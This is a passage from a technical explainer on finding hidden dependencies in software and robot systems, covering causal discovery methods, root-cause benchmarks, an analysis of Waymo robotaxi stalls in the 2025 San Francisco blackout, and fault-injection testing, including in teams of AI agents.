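|---|---|---|
| All minutes | 50 of 200 (25%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |
| Planner late | 48 of 160 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Planner on time | 2 of 40 (5%) | 36 of 720 (5%) |

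Hard braking is more than three times as common when the map server is slow. But the map server's speed makes no difference among the minutes when the planner is late, or among those when it is on time. Map speed and braking are therefore independent once the analyst accounts for the planner's timing, so the graph connects them through the planner and needs no direct arrow between them.

The best-known method of this kind is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts with a graph that links every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent once some of the others are held fixed. Percentages in real data rarely match exactly, so the algorithm uses a statistical test to decide whether a remaining difference could be due to chance.

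The other idea is prediction over time. One series of measurements "Granger-causes" another (the term is named after the economist Clive Granger) if its past values improve a forecast based on the second series' own past. Suppose an analyst can predict the planner's response time from its previous values with a typical error of 40 milliseconds, and adding the map server's response time from the previous second cuts the error to 15 milliseconds. When the analyst forecasts the map server's response time instead, the error stays at 22 milliseconds after adding the planner's past values. The analyst therefore draws an arrow in the graph from the map server to the planner, but not from the planner to the map server.

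This test requires the time between measurements to be shorter than the time the effect takes to occur. If the operator saves one value a minute and the map server affects the planner within a fifth of a second, the changes in both components appear in the same row, and the map server's earlier values don't help forecast the planner's.

### Why the arrows can be wrong

The braking table is consistent with three different graphs:

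- The map server delays the planner, and the late planner causes hard braking.
- Hard braking delays the planner, and the late planner slows the map server.
- The late planner causes both the hard braking and the slow map server.

In all three, map speed and braking are related overall but independent once the analyst accounts for the planner, so more data of the same kind would not help to choose between them. The operator can probably dismiss the second from knowledge of how cars work. The third is harder to dismiss, because a late planner might send repeated requests that overload the map server. Slowing the map server deliberately would show whether the first or the third is correct.

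Observation can reveal the direction of some arrows. Suppose the planner is late exactly when the map server is slow or the processor is hot, and these two conditions are unrelated. If we look only at the minutes when the planner was late, the two conditions are related, because if the map server was fast, the processor must have been hot. None of the three graphs above produces this pattern, so when the PC algorithm finds it, the algorithm can draw arrows from both conditions to the planner.

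An unrecorded common cause can make two components look linked when neither affects the other. For example, heat might slow both the tracker and the program that fetches maps, so that each is late, independently of the other, in half of 200 hot minutes and 5% of 800 cool minutes. Across all 1,000 minutes, the map program is late in 37% of the minutes when the tracker is late, but only 10% of the others. An analyst without temperature records would see a strong link that no other variable explains. With those records, the analyst could examine hot and cool minutes separately and would find no link in either group, because the map program is late equally often whether or not the tracker is.

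Leaving out a common cause can reverse the apparent relationship between two variables. *CARE* (Hossen, Kharade and colleagues, 2023) describes a navigating robot whose missions appeared more likely to succeed when its path planner failed more often. When the analysis accounted for obstacle cost, a measure of the obstacles along the route, more planning failures were associated with fewer successful missions.

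Granger's test has the same weakness. If heat slows the map program after one second and the tracker after three, the map program's past behaviour will help predict the tracker's, and the graph will show a false arrow from the map program to the tracker.

One method, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), allows for unrecorded common causes. When the data fit more than one explanation, it marks the link as undecided, meaning that one variable may cause the other, something unrecorded may affect both, or both may be true. This avoids overstating the evidence, but the operator still has to identify any unrecorded cause.

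### Tests on cloud software

Much of the evidence on how well these methods work in computer systems comes from microservice applications, such as websites built from many small programs that call each other. These applications are easier to test than cars because researchers can run an entire demo online shop and break parts of it on purpose.

Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, tested nine causal discovery methods, including PC, FCI and Granger. They used synthetic data generated from a known graph so that they could count the correct arrows. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of reported arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that are reported. A perfect score is 1.

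With default settings, the best score was 0.54 on graphs of 10 variables and 0.38 on graphs of 50. The lowest score was 0.04. If a graph has 100 real arrows and a method reports 100, a score of 0.38 means that 38 are right and 62 are wrong. Ignoring the direction of the arrows raised the best scores to 0.76 and 0.48, so the methods were better at finding links than at identifying their direction. More data often helped. On one set of 10-variable graphs, FCI's score rose from 0.25 with 125 rows of data to 0.5 with 4,000.

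The researchers also tested 21 methods for finding the root cause of a failure. Many of these first build a causal graph and then search it for the service where the failure began. The tests used three demonstration applications, the largest of which, Train Ticket, has 64 services and produced 212 measurements. To cause failures, the researchers overloaded processors, leaked memory, strained disks, delayed network messages and dropped packets.

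Each method ranked the services by how likely they were to have caused the failure. The score is the chance that the true cause is among the first *k* services, averaged over *k* from 1 to 5. The researchers also scored a random choice, which they believed no earlier evaluation had done. The ranges below cover the five types of fault on Train Ticket. Some methods need the failure's start time as input, and the last column shows their results when that time was 60 seconds too late.

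| Method | Builds a causal graph | Score | Score with time 60 seconds late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No | 0.06–0.08 | Needs no time |
| PC, then a ranking of the graph by PageRank | Yes | 0.07–0.15 | Needs no time |
| CausalRCA | Yes | 0.11–0.53 | Needs no time |
| CIRCA | Yes | 0.57–0.93 | 0–0.10 |
| NSigma | No | 0.61–0.96 | 0–0.12 |
| BARO | No | 0.66–0.96 | 0.72–0.99 |

NSigma and BARO compare each measurement before and after the failure and rank the services by how much their measurements changed. This took a hundredth of a second, whereas the PC method took about two minutes and CausalRCA about 22 minutes. The researchers developed BARO themselves, so its results call for some caution, but NSigma, which others developed, did about as well when given the correct failure time. An incorrect time affected BARO less because it uses medians, which a few misplaced readings hardly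 change.

Results on synthetic data did not reliably predict results on the demonstration applications. A method called RCD scored 0.89 on 10-variable data from its own generator but only 0.01 to 0.31 on Train Ticket. BARO scored 0.22 on the same synthetic data and at least 0.66 on Train Ticket. Pham and colleagues attribute such differences to the way the generators create faults. RCD's generator changes how likely a variable is to take each value from 0 to 5, while faults in a running system often appear as a surge, such as a jump in processor use. The mismatch also casts doubt on the F1 scores for causal graphs, which the researchers measured only on synthetic data because nobody had a complete and correct graph of the running applications.

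*RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger benchmark from the same group, contains 735 failures of 11 types, including programming errors. On a set of Train Ticket failures with six types of fault, CIRCA averaged 0.46 at best and RCD 0.54. TraceRCA, which uses recorded traces of requests, averaged 0.77. When good traces exist, an operator should probably use them before inferring a graph from measurements.

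A causal graph may still be useful for a short list of suspected services. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (Pham, 2026) presents TORAI, which groups services by the severity of their symptoms and then builds a graph within each group. TORAI averaged 0.89 on the same Train Ticket failures, a modest improvement on BARO's score of about 0.8. Pham developed both methods.

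### A harder test with short records

Operators often have much less data than these benchmarks provide. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (July 2026) tested PC, FCI, LiNGAM (another causal discovery method) and Granger on 70 failures from OpenRCA, a public benchmark. Each failure came with half an hour of data at one reading a minute, or about 30 rows. Despite the paper's title, the telemetry came from a system modelled on a demonstration shop, with deliberately injected faults.

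The researchers gave every method a large hint by supplying only measurements from the level at which the fault occurred, such as a single program or a whole computer. As a control, they ranked the components by their largest deviation from normal, without using a graph. The true cause was among the control's top three choices in 64.3% of cases, compared with 52.9% for FCI, 47.1% for PC, 45.7% for Granger, 40.0% for LiNGAM and 34.5% by chance. Without the hint, the control's figure fell to 14.3%, close to chance for the full set of measurements. Knowing which measurements to examine therefore mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

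Gopal and Krishnan present these as limits of the setup they tested, not of causal discovery in general. The setup was difficult because more than half of the faults began less than 30 minutes after the previous one, so many records contained the remains of an earlier failure. There were also far more measurements than rows. One source still had 640 measurements after the researchers removed the useless ones, and these form 204,480 pairs. Testing every pair with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 10,000 links by chance.

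An operator trying causal discovery should start with perhaps ten measured variables chosen to investigate a particular suspicion, and include likely common causes such as temperature and workload. It helps to have thousands of rows of data rather than dozens, and to rule out impossible causal links in advance. The resulting graph is best treated as a list of possible dependencies to test.

### Evidence from robots

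Hossen and colleagues followed much of this advice in CARE, a method for finding which settings cause a robot's missions to fail. A robot's navigation software can have over 200 settings, such as how far to stay from obstacles, and a bad combination may leave the robot stuck or waste its battery.

The researchers ran 400 missions with a simulated Husky, a wheeled robot that had to visit five places, and chose the settings at random each time. They then used FCI to build a graph with three layers, in which settings could affect intermediate measurements, such as the distance travelled, and these could affect energy use and mission success. They ruled out arrows from one setting to another and from results back to settings. Where FCI left a link undecided, they used a rule based on entropy, a measure of randomness, to choose between a direction and a hidden common cause. The rule always gives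 an answer, but it depends on an assumption about which explanation is simpler.

CARE then ranked the settings by their estimated effect. To check the ranking, the researchers took two settings each from ranks 1, 3 and 4, and ran 50 trials per rank in which they varied only those two. On the physical Husky, the variance in energy use was 64.4 for rank 1, 26.6 for rank 3 and 12.4 for rank 4, which matches the ranking. The variances for mission success were closer together, at 2.46, 2.17 and 1.60. The researchers left out rank 2 because its estimated effect was too close to those of the neighbouring ranks. The check therefore shows that CARE can separate strong influences from weak ones, but gives little evidence of whether it can correctly order settings with similar effects.

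They also reported that CARE identified root causes with 95% accuracy, and that accuracy was 8% lower when they applied the simulated Husky's graph to a different physical robot, the Turtlebot 3. These figures include the settings that CARE correctly did not identify as causes. If 3 of 30 settings caused a fault, a method that identified no settings as causes would still be 90% accurate. CARE's F1 score was 24% higher than that of an existing method based on correlations, which is a more informative comparison.

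CARE had a big advantage over ordinary monitoring because the researchers chose the settings at random, so nothing else could have influenced both the settings and the outcome. In normal service, an operator might turn down a robot's speed on crowded days, when missions are more likely to fail, and the records would then make low speed look like a cause of the failures.

Bug reports are another source of evidence about how robot components depend on each other. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines 121 interaction bugs from ten projects that use the Robot Operating System. Of these, 83 arose between software components, 18 between software and hardware, and 20 between the robot and its surroundings.

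Message traffic would reveal some of these bugs easily. In 23 cases, developers had connected the components wrongly. For example, a laser scanner might publish its data on a channel called "laser_scan" while the mapping component listens on "scan" and so receives nothing. An operator who compares the recorded traffic with the intended design would see the missing link.

Another 23 bugs involved timing or the scheduling of tasks within a component, and many would be hard to see in traffic. In one, a robot's software deleted an old map from memory when a new map arrived. If a laser scan arrived at that moment, another part of the same component tried to read the deleted map and crashed. The crash depended on the order in which the two messages arrived, but a dependency graph built from traffic would show both links as normal.

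These numbers don't show how often each problem occurs in service. Chen and colleagues searched for bugs by keyword and kept only those that developers had understood and fixed, so their sample leaves out hidden dependencies that nobody has noticed.

### Dependencies that leave no record

These methods can find a dependency only if it leaves evidence in the recorded data. Causal discovery can detect a cause only if that cause varies. If the imaginary car's tracker always takes exactly 100 milliseconds, its delay will not correlate with anything, including the close passes it causes. The convolution method could still find the link, because it is visible in the messages.

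A dependency that was not used during the recording leaves no trace in either kind of data. Suppose the planner switches to a backup server with a year-old map when the main map server fails. If the main server worked throughout three months of recording, the planner never contacted the backup, so any dependency graph built from the traffic will omit it.

If a link does not appear in *n* independent tasks, an operator can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 3/*n* of such tasks. After 30,000 tasks, that means fewer than 1 in 10,000. But this holds only while future tasks resemble the recorded ones, and a power cut or a sudden rush of requests may activate many previously unused links at once. With each dependency map, the operator should therefore store a note of the workloads, operating modes and failures that occurred during the recording, and a list of every backup and fallback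 in the design that never appeared in the traffic.

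## A dependency that appeared only under load: robotaxis in the 2025 San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, suspended its service that evening after some of its cars stopped at dark junctions to wait for advice from remote workers. The cars used their link to these workers every day, so a dependency map drawn from ordinary traffic would have included it, but would not have shown what would happen when hundreds of cars needed the same few people at once.

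A judge at the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless taxi services, asked Waymo for the number, length and cause of the stops. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company would not give the figures at a public conference on 9 January. Three weeks later, it released some of them in a filing. Waymo (2026) explains there that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car requests remote assistance, meaning advice from a person at a distance, to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits at the junction for the answer.

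Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, written days after the blackout, describes these checks as a precaution that dated from the company's early deployment and had worked well in smaller outages.

The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on transport, fire and emergency records. Together the two accounts give this timeline:

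| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 pm | Some traffic lights are dark, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them | Waymo |
| 2.20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down | Waymo |
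| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| About 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of stopped cars than at any other time | SFMTA |

The filing doesn't explain why requests surged five hours into the outage. The sun sets just before 5 pm in San Francisco in late December, so unlit signals may have become harder to interpret, but this is a guess. Waymo could test it by comparing the request rate with light levels and with the number of dark signals its cars met each hour.

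### Counting the stops

Waymo counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo counted 62 manual retrievals.

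KQED refers to "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Both mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. At most 829 cars can have stopped, and the average was 1.9 stops per car, though some may have stopped many times and others not at all.

Not every stop involved a dark traffic signal. Waymo points out that the total may include cars held up by congestion, erratic drivers or an ordinary difficult merge. It also argues that only an expert reviewing each stop could tell whether the car needed help.

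The measure can also understate a problem, because it leaves out stops shorter than two minutes and counts all longer ones equally. If 100 cars each block a lane for 110 seconds, they block lanes for about three hours in total but add nothing to the count. A single car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes adds one. The 1,593 stops must have lasted at least 53 hours in total, but Waymo has not published their duration.

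### The harm in the city's records

SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Another Waymo car fully blocked a street near an active fire and delayed a fire crew.

Emergency dispatchers who needed Waymo to move its cars called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline.

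The city warns that its staff had more urgent work than recording stalled cars, so its figures are probably too low. It also can't fully separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the outage. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and the large majority had nothing to do with driverless vehicles.

The city has records of at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car, while Waymo knows of two. In its filing, Waymo declines to speculate about the responders' experience and argues that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's proceeding. KQED reports that the company apologised at the March hearing and took responsibility for "communication gaps".

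### How a queue could have formed

Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent or how long the cars waited for a response. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help. A simple model can still show how a modest change in demand could overwhelm the workers who respond to requests.

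Suppose a car drives for *Z* minutes after each answer before it needs to ask again, and then waits *R* minutes for the next answer, including the time the worker spends on it. Each round takes *R* + *Z* minutes, so *N* cars send *N*/(*R* + *Z*) requests a minute. In a steady state, this equals *X*, the number of requests the workers answer per minute. Rearranging gives:

*R* = *N*/*X* − *Z*

This is the law for a closed queue, in which the same cars keep coming back. The queue can't grow without limit, because a waiting car doesn't send another request.

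The inputs are partly published and partly assumed:

- **Published:** *N* is 829, from Waymo's filing. There are about 70 workers on duty worldwide, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), though this figure dates from two months after the blackout.
- **Assumed:** Each answer takes a worker 30 seconds. All 829 cars are on the road together, and all 70 workers are free to help them. The values of *Z* are also assumed.

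At two answers a minute each, 70 workers can handle 140 requests a minute.

| Time between requests (*Z*) | Answers per minute (*X*) | Workers busy | Time to get an answer (*R*) | Cars waiting for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 53 | 27 | 30 seconds | 27 |
| 6 minutes | 128 | 64 | 30 seconds | 64 |
| 5 minutes | 140 | 70 | 55 seconds | 129 |
| 4 minutes | 140 | 70 | 1.9 minutes | 269 |
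| 2 minutes | 140 | 70 | 3.9 minutes | 549 |

Requests can more than double, from 53 to 128 a minute, without affecting the waiting time. Real requests come in bunches, so short queues would form a little earlier. The workers reach their limit when each car sends a request about every 5.4 minutes. Beyond that point, each minute cut from the time between requests adds a minute to the wait. With a request every two minutes, about two-thirds of the cars are standing still at any moment.

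These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If each answer took 10 seconds, the workers could handle 420 requests a minute and there would be no queue even at the highest demand in the table. That is possible, because Waymo describes the average time from request to answer as "a matter of seconds" in a letter released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Waymo also says in the letter that cars usually resolve their own question before a worker replies, which would shorten the queue. The 829 cars were probably not all in the area at once. With 500 cars and a request every two minutes, the wait would be 1.6 minutes instead of 3.9.

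Other simplifications make the model underestimate the wait. The 70 workers served Waymo's whole national fleet of about 3,000 cars, and each worker can answer only the kinds of request they have trained for. If the other 2,171 cars were also on the road and each asked for help once an hour through the same queue, the wait would rise to just under six minutes for everyone. A car in Phoenix would then wait longer because the lights were out in San Francisco. The wait in each city would depend on how often cars in the other asked for help, even though the cars exchange no messages.

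The model therefore makes Waymo's account plausible, but it can't establish how long the queue really was.

### Other possible explanations

Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, offered several explanations, which he labelled as speculation. The power cut might have disrupted wireless communications, so that the cars could not receive advice. The cars might have received advice and rejected it, which Waymo designed them to do when they judge it unsafe. Or the company might have been poor at sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of workers alone. Smith later added Waymo's statement about a backlog.

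An investigator could distinguish these explanations by recording when each car sent a request for help, when a worker took the request, when the answer reached the car, and when the car moved.

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Too few workers | Requests wait while every qualified worker is busy |
| Poor queue management | Requests wait while qualified workers are free, or pass from one worker to another |
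| Lost communications | Cars log requests that the workers never receive, or workers send answers that never arrive |
| Rejected advice | Answers reach the cars, but the cars don't follow them |

A complete loss of communications seems unlikely, because Waymo says its workers received the requests and answered them late. Its published figures are not enough to rule out the other explanations. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at the March hearing that it had since created a system for prioritising operational problems, which is weak evidence that queue management had been part of the trouble.

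Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. If three cars in a line are waiting for advice and a worker answers the two at the back first, neither can move, and both may have to ask again. In the model, if a third of all answers went to blocked cars, useful answers would fall from 140 to 93 a minute. With a request every two minutes, the average wait would rise from 3.9 to 6.9 minutes.

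### Warning signs and repairs

A monitor that checked each car separately would probably have missed the problem, because a car that stopped at a dark signal, sent a confirmation request and waited was working as Waymo designed it to. The warning signs were in the combined records of many cars and the people advising them.

In the model, the request rate and the share of busy workers both rise well before a queue forms. An alert on waiting time would come only after that. The commission's count of stops would rise later still, because the average wait reaches two minutes only when each car sends requests more often than once every 3.9 minutes.

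Location would have helped too. If an operator normally receives two questions about dark signals every ten minutes and then receives 40 from 30 junctions in one district, a power cut is much more likely than 30 separate faults. A later section explains how to tell such clusters from those that arise by chance.

Waymo already had some of this information. It told Senator Markey in a letter that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing. An earlier emergency had also suggested that the hotline could fail under pressure. On 8 June 2025, according to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

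After the blackout, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It also introduced a way to mark a region as blacked out, so cars there have more context and ask for help less often. At the March hearing, the company said it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but it would not say how many people it had hired.

In the model, preventing a queue would take 166 workers when each car sends a request every two minutes. Marking the outage region could reduce that to 70 if each car then sent a request only every 5.4 minutes. Marking seems the better repair, although it removes some of the human checks at dark junctions and makes the cars depend on an accurate outage map. It is uncertain how much safety those checks add, since workers can also give wrong advice, as one did in a school-bus case discussed later. Waymo should therefore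 compare how its cars behave at dark signals, and how long they wait, with and without the check.

### What regulators did afterwards

The regulators' later documents contain no finding on the cause of the stops. In August, California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an expansion of Waymo's service. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but commission staff ruled that its concerns were outside the scope of their review. Staff did ask Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions and found its reply responsive, but this was a judgement on Waymo's procedures rather than on what happened in December. California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September in the same proceeding as Waymo's filing, doesn't list the stops among the issues it resolves,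 and it leaves the proceeding open.

New rules deal with the consequences instead. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved regulations in April requiring companies to respond to emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. On 4 July, Waymo cars were again involved in gridlock, this time during the city's holiday celebrations, and the mayor asked for statewide standards, according to *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). Large crowds can cause different problems from blackouts, so this doesn't show that the blackout repairs failed. But an alert that counts only requests about dark signals could miss a surge in requests with another cause.

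In September, the governor signed SB 1246, which sets new emergency response requirements for these companies, as SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports. According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), the law allows fines of up to $10,000 when a vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes and requires stronger operator support from 2028. To enforce the 30-minute limit, officials will need to know how long each obstruction lasted, but San Francisco told the commission in February that it had no access to Waymo's detailed records of where its cars had stopped and for how long.

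## Confirming a suspected dependency by disturbing the system

Passive records may not show which of two components depends on the other, as with the map server and the planner in the table of hard braking. An operator can settle this by slowing the map server on purpose. If the planner is then late more often, the map server affects it. Engineers call this fault injection, which means delaying, corrupting or removing something in a system to see what else changes.

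The operator should choose at random when to inject the fault. Otherwise a common cause such as heat, which might slow both the map server and the planner, could still explain the result. If the operator tosses a coin each minute to decide whether to slow the map server, about half the hot minutes and half the cool ones get the delay. Neither heat nor any unrecorded cause can then explain a difference between the minutes with the delay and those without it.

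### A test from start to finish

Suppose an agent, B, checks invoices. Its operator suspects that B fails more often when a document store, A, is slow, although the design shows no link between them.

1. **State the suspected link.** The operator writes down that B will fail more often when A answers half a second late, and that a failure means no correct total within 60 seconds. Writing this down first avoids the chance findings that come from searching through many measurements afterwards.
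2. **Choose the smallest disturbance that could show the link.** A is sometimes half a second late in ordinary service, so this delay is realistic. A ten-second delay might set off time-outs that never occur normally, and so reveal a different dependency.
3. **Limit who can be harmed.** The operator uses copies of old invoices and disconnects B from the payment system. A switch removes the delay automatically if failures pass a set limit, and the operator tests the switch first.
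4. **Randomise.** A program assigns 400 of 800 invoices to the delay at random. The other 400 pass through the same injection software with the delay set to zero, in case the software itself slows B.
5. **Compare.** B fails on 12 of the 400 ordinary runs (3%) and 40 of the 400 delayed runs (10%).
6. **Stop.** The operator ends the test at the planned number of runs, removes the delay and checks that B's failure rate returns to normal.

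The difference is 7 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance between repeated tests, is

√(0.03 × 0.97/400 + 0.10 × 0.90/400) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 points.

The difference is therefore about 4 standard errors. If the delay had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 tests. The true effect probably lies between 3.6 and 10.4 points.

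With only 50 runs in each group, the same percentages would have differed by 1.4 standard errors, which is inconclusive. About 190 runs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point effect.

Checking the results along the way and stopping as soon as they look convincing makes a false finding more likely. An operator who checks five times at equal intervals, and stops at the first difference that would pass a 5% test, will find an effect about 14% of the time when none exists. Stopping early because of harm needs much weaker evidence.

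The calculation also assumes that the runs don't affect each other, but a delayed run might leave a queue that slows the next one. The operator can reduce this effect by switching the delay on and off for whole hours, but runs in the same hour then share conditions. With 40 runs an hour and a correlation of 0.05 between failures in the same hour, the standard error rises by a factor of 1.7, and the difference in the example falls to about 2.4 standard errors.

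The test shows that delaying A makes B fail more often. It doesn't show how, since B might read from the store directly or merely share a processor with it. It also doesn't show that A causes most of B's failures. If A is half a second late in 5% of ordinary runs, this link accounts for only about 12% of B's ordinary failures.

A test that shows no difference is harder to interpret. The delay may have been too short, a backup may have taken over, or the injection may not have worked. The trace should record every injected fault so the operator can at least rule out a failed injection.

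### Replay, simulation and live trials

The safest way to disturb a component is to replay recorded inputs with one thing changed. The operator of the imaginary car could feed its planner an hour of recorded position reports, then feed it the same reports delayed by 100 milliseconds, and compare the paths. But the recorded inputs don't change in response to the planner. If the planner brakes harder in the replay than it did on the road, by 1 metre per second squared, the car should be 2 metres behind its recorded position after two seconds, and later inputs no longer match the planner's choices. Replay therefore works best for testing a component's immediate response. With a language model, the operator also has to run each input several times, because the answers vary even when nothing has changed.

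A simulator does react, and a simulated collision injures nobody. But it contains only the dependencies its builders put in. If they modelled the tracker and the map program as separate programs with unlimited computing power, no experiment in the simulator will reveal that the two compete for a processor. A simulator is therefore more useful for measuring the consequences of a known link than for ruling out unknown ones.

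Engineers can also run a component on live inputs without letting it act, which is often called shadow mode. A second copy of the planner receives delayed positions while the car drives, and a recorder saves the paths the copy would have chosen. This exposes the copy to real traffic at little risk, but it can't show how cyclists or other components would have responded to those paths. Running the copy on the same processor might also take computing power from the real planner, slowing it and creating a new dependency.

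A limited live trial includes these reactions, but it exposes real users to the disturbance. Suppose a service handles 20,000 tasks a day, and the operator puts 1% of them in the trial and delays half of those. The trial reaches 400 delayed tasks in four days and, at the effect size found above, causes about 28 extra failures. The operator has to decide beforehand whether that many failures are acceptable. They may be acceptable if the service processes invoices, but a test on cars should be run on a closed track.

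Small trials can miss dependencies that appear only under load. In the earlier model of Waymo's remote workers, a trial might make 8 of the 829 cars ask for help every two minutes instead of every 15. Total requests would rise from about 53 to 56 a minute. The workers could answer 140 a minute, so no queue would form.

### Outages and updates as natural experiments

Sometimes an event disturbs the system without the operator's intervention. The operator can use it as a natural experiment if its timing was unrelated to the behaviour under study. Outages are valuable because they break links that nobody would risk breaking on purpose.

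Outages are hard to interpret mainly because they usually change several things at once. The San Francisco blackout knocked out traffic lights, disrupted traffic and cut power to Waymo's own facilities, so comparing the cars before and after can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

A comparison group helps separate the effect of a disturbance from changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose a supplier updates its model in one region, and task failures there rise from 3% to 6%. In regions without the update, they rise from 3% to 4% over the same week. The best estimate of the update's effect is 2 percentage points rather than 3, assuming failures in the updated region would otherwise have risen as much as elsewhere. That assumption is questionable if the supplier chose the region because it was already having trouble. An operator who controls the update can avoid this problem by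 installing it first on a randomly chosen half of the fleet.

### Injecting faults into a team of AI agents

Faults are fairly easy to inject into teams of AI agents because software carries all their messages. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that wraps an existing team instead of replacing the software that runs it.

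The developer first marks boundaries in the team's code, such as the start of a task, each agent's step, and selected messages, tool calls and model calls. The tool records these as spans in an OpenTelemetry trace. When one agent sends a message to another, the tool attaches the trace information to the message and restores it on arrival, so the trace doesn't split in two. After an ordinary run, the developer writes a rule that specifies a fault and where it should occur, then runs the same task again.

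| Boundary | Faults the tool can inject |
|---|---|
| Sending a message to another agent | Delay, drop or shorten the message |
| Receiving a message | Delay or discard it |
| Calling a tool | Delay, time-out, "tool not found" error, malformed result |
| Calling a language model | Delay, time-out, rate-limit error, network error, malformed answer |

A rule can apply to one phase of the work, one agent, or one sender-receiver pair. The disturbed operation keeps its normal type in the trace, with extra fields for the fault and the rule that caused it, so an analyst can compare an ordinary run with a faulty one step by step.

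In the earlier example, a coding agent's program worked only because a reviewing agent renamed a file. The operator could test this dependency by making the reviewer's renaming tool return a "tool not found" error. If the program then fails to load in most runs with the error and few without it, the operator has confirmed the dependency.

Seyedghorban and colleagues tested the tool on a small demonstration team, in which a planner sends a plan to a coder, and on ChatDev, a larger team whose agents design, write and test software. Each team did 30 programming tasks five times under each of three conditions: no fault, a one-second delay at the first model call in planning, and a one-second delay to a message from planner to coder. The researchers divided the extra running time by the injected delay and called the result amplification. A value of 1 means a one-second delay made the whole task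 one second longer.

| Team | Delayed operation | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Model call | 1.053 | 1.036 |
| Demonstration | Message | 1.295 | 1.390 |
| ChatDev | Model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | Message | 59.2 | 6.6 |

In ChatDev, a one-second delay lengthened the work by 48 or 59 seconds on average. The researchers interpret this as a small disturbance cascading through many later messages and model calls.

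This is possible, but the numbers aren't enough to establish it. A delayed message contains the same text as one that arrives on time, so the extra minute must have some other cause, such as a time-out that makes an agent start again. It could also be chance, because a team of agents may do the same task differently each time. The paper gives no confidence intervals. If ChatDev's running time on the same task typically varied by three minutes, the difference between two averages of 150 runs would have a standard error of about 21 seconds, and a measured average of 48 extra seconds would be compatible with a true average increase of anywhere from about 7 to 89 seconds. The averages also suggest that delaying the message did more harm, while the medians suggest the opposite.

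The experiments show that the tool can run the same tasks with and without a fault and record both runs in a comparable form. They measured only running time, so they don't show whether the delays made the finished programs worse. Users have to compare the traces themselves, and the tool cannot yet inject faults into an agent's memory.

### Redundant components that fail together

Engineers often add a second component so that a system survives the failure of the first. The benefit depends on the two failing independently, but ordinary records rarely show whether they do, because good components seldom fail.

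Suppose two channels, such as two obstacle detectors, each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 cases. If their failures are independent, both miss it in 0.001 × 0.001 of cases, or once in a million. Now suppose that tests find 40 joint failures in a million. The correlation between the failures is

(0.00004 − 0.000001) / (0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.04.

Even with a correlation of only 0.04, when one channel fails, the other fails 4% of the time instead of 0.1%. The second channel is still worth having because it makes a complete miss 25 times rarer, but the designer expected 1,000 times. A safety case that assumed independence would therefore underestimate the rate of complete misses by a factor of 40.

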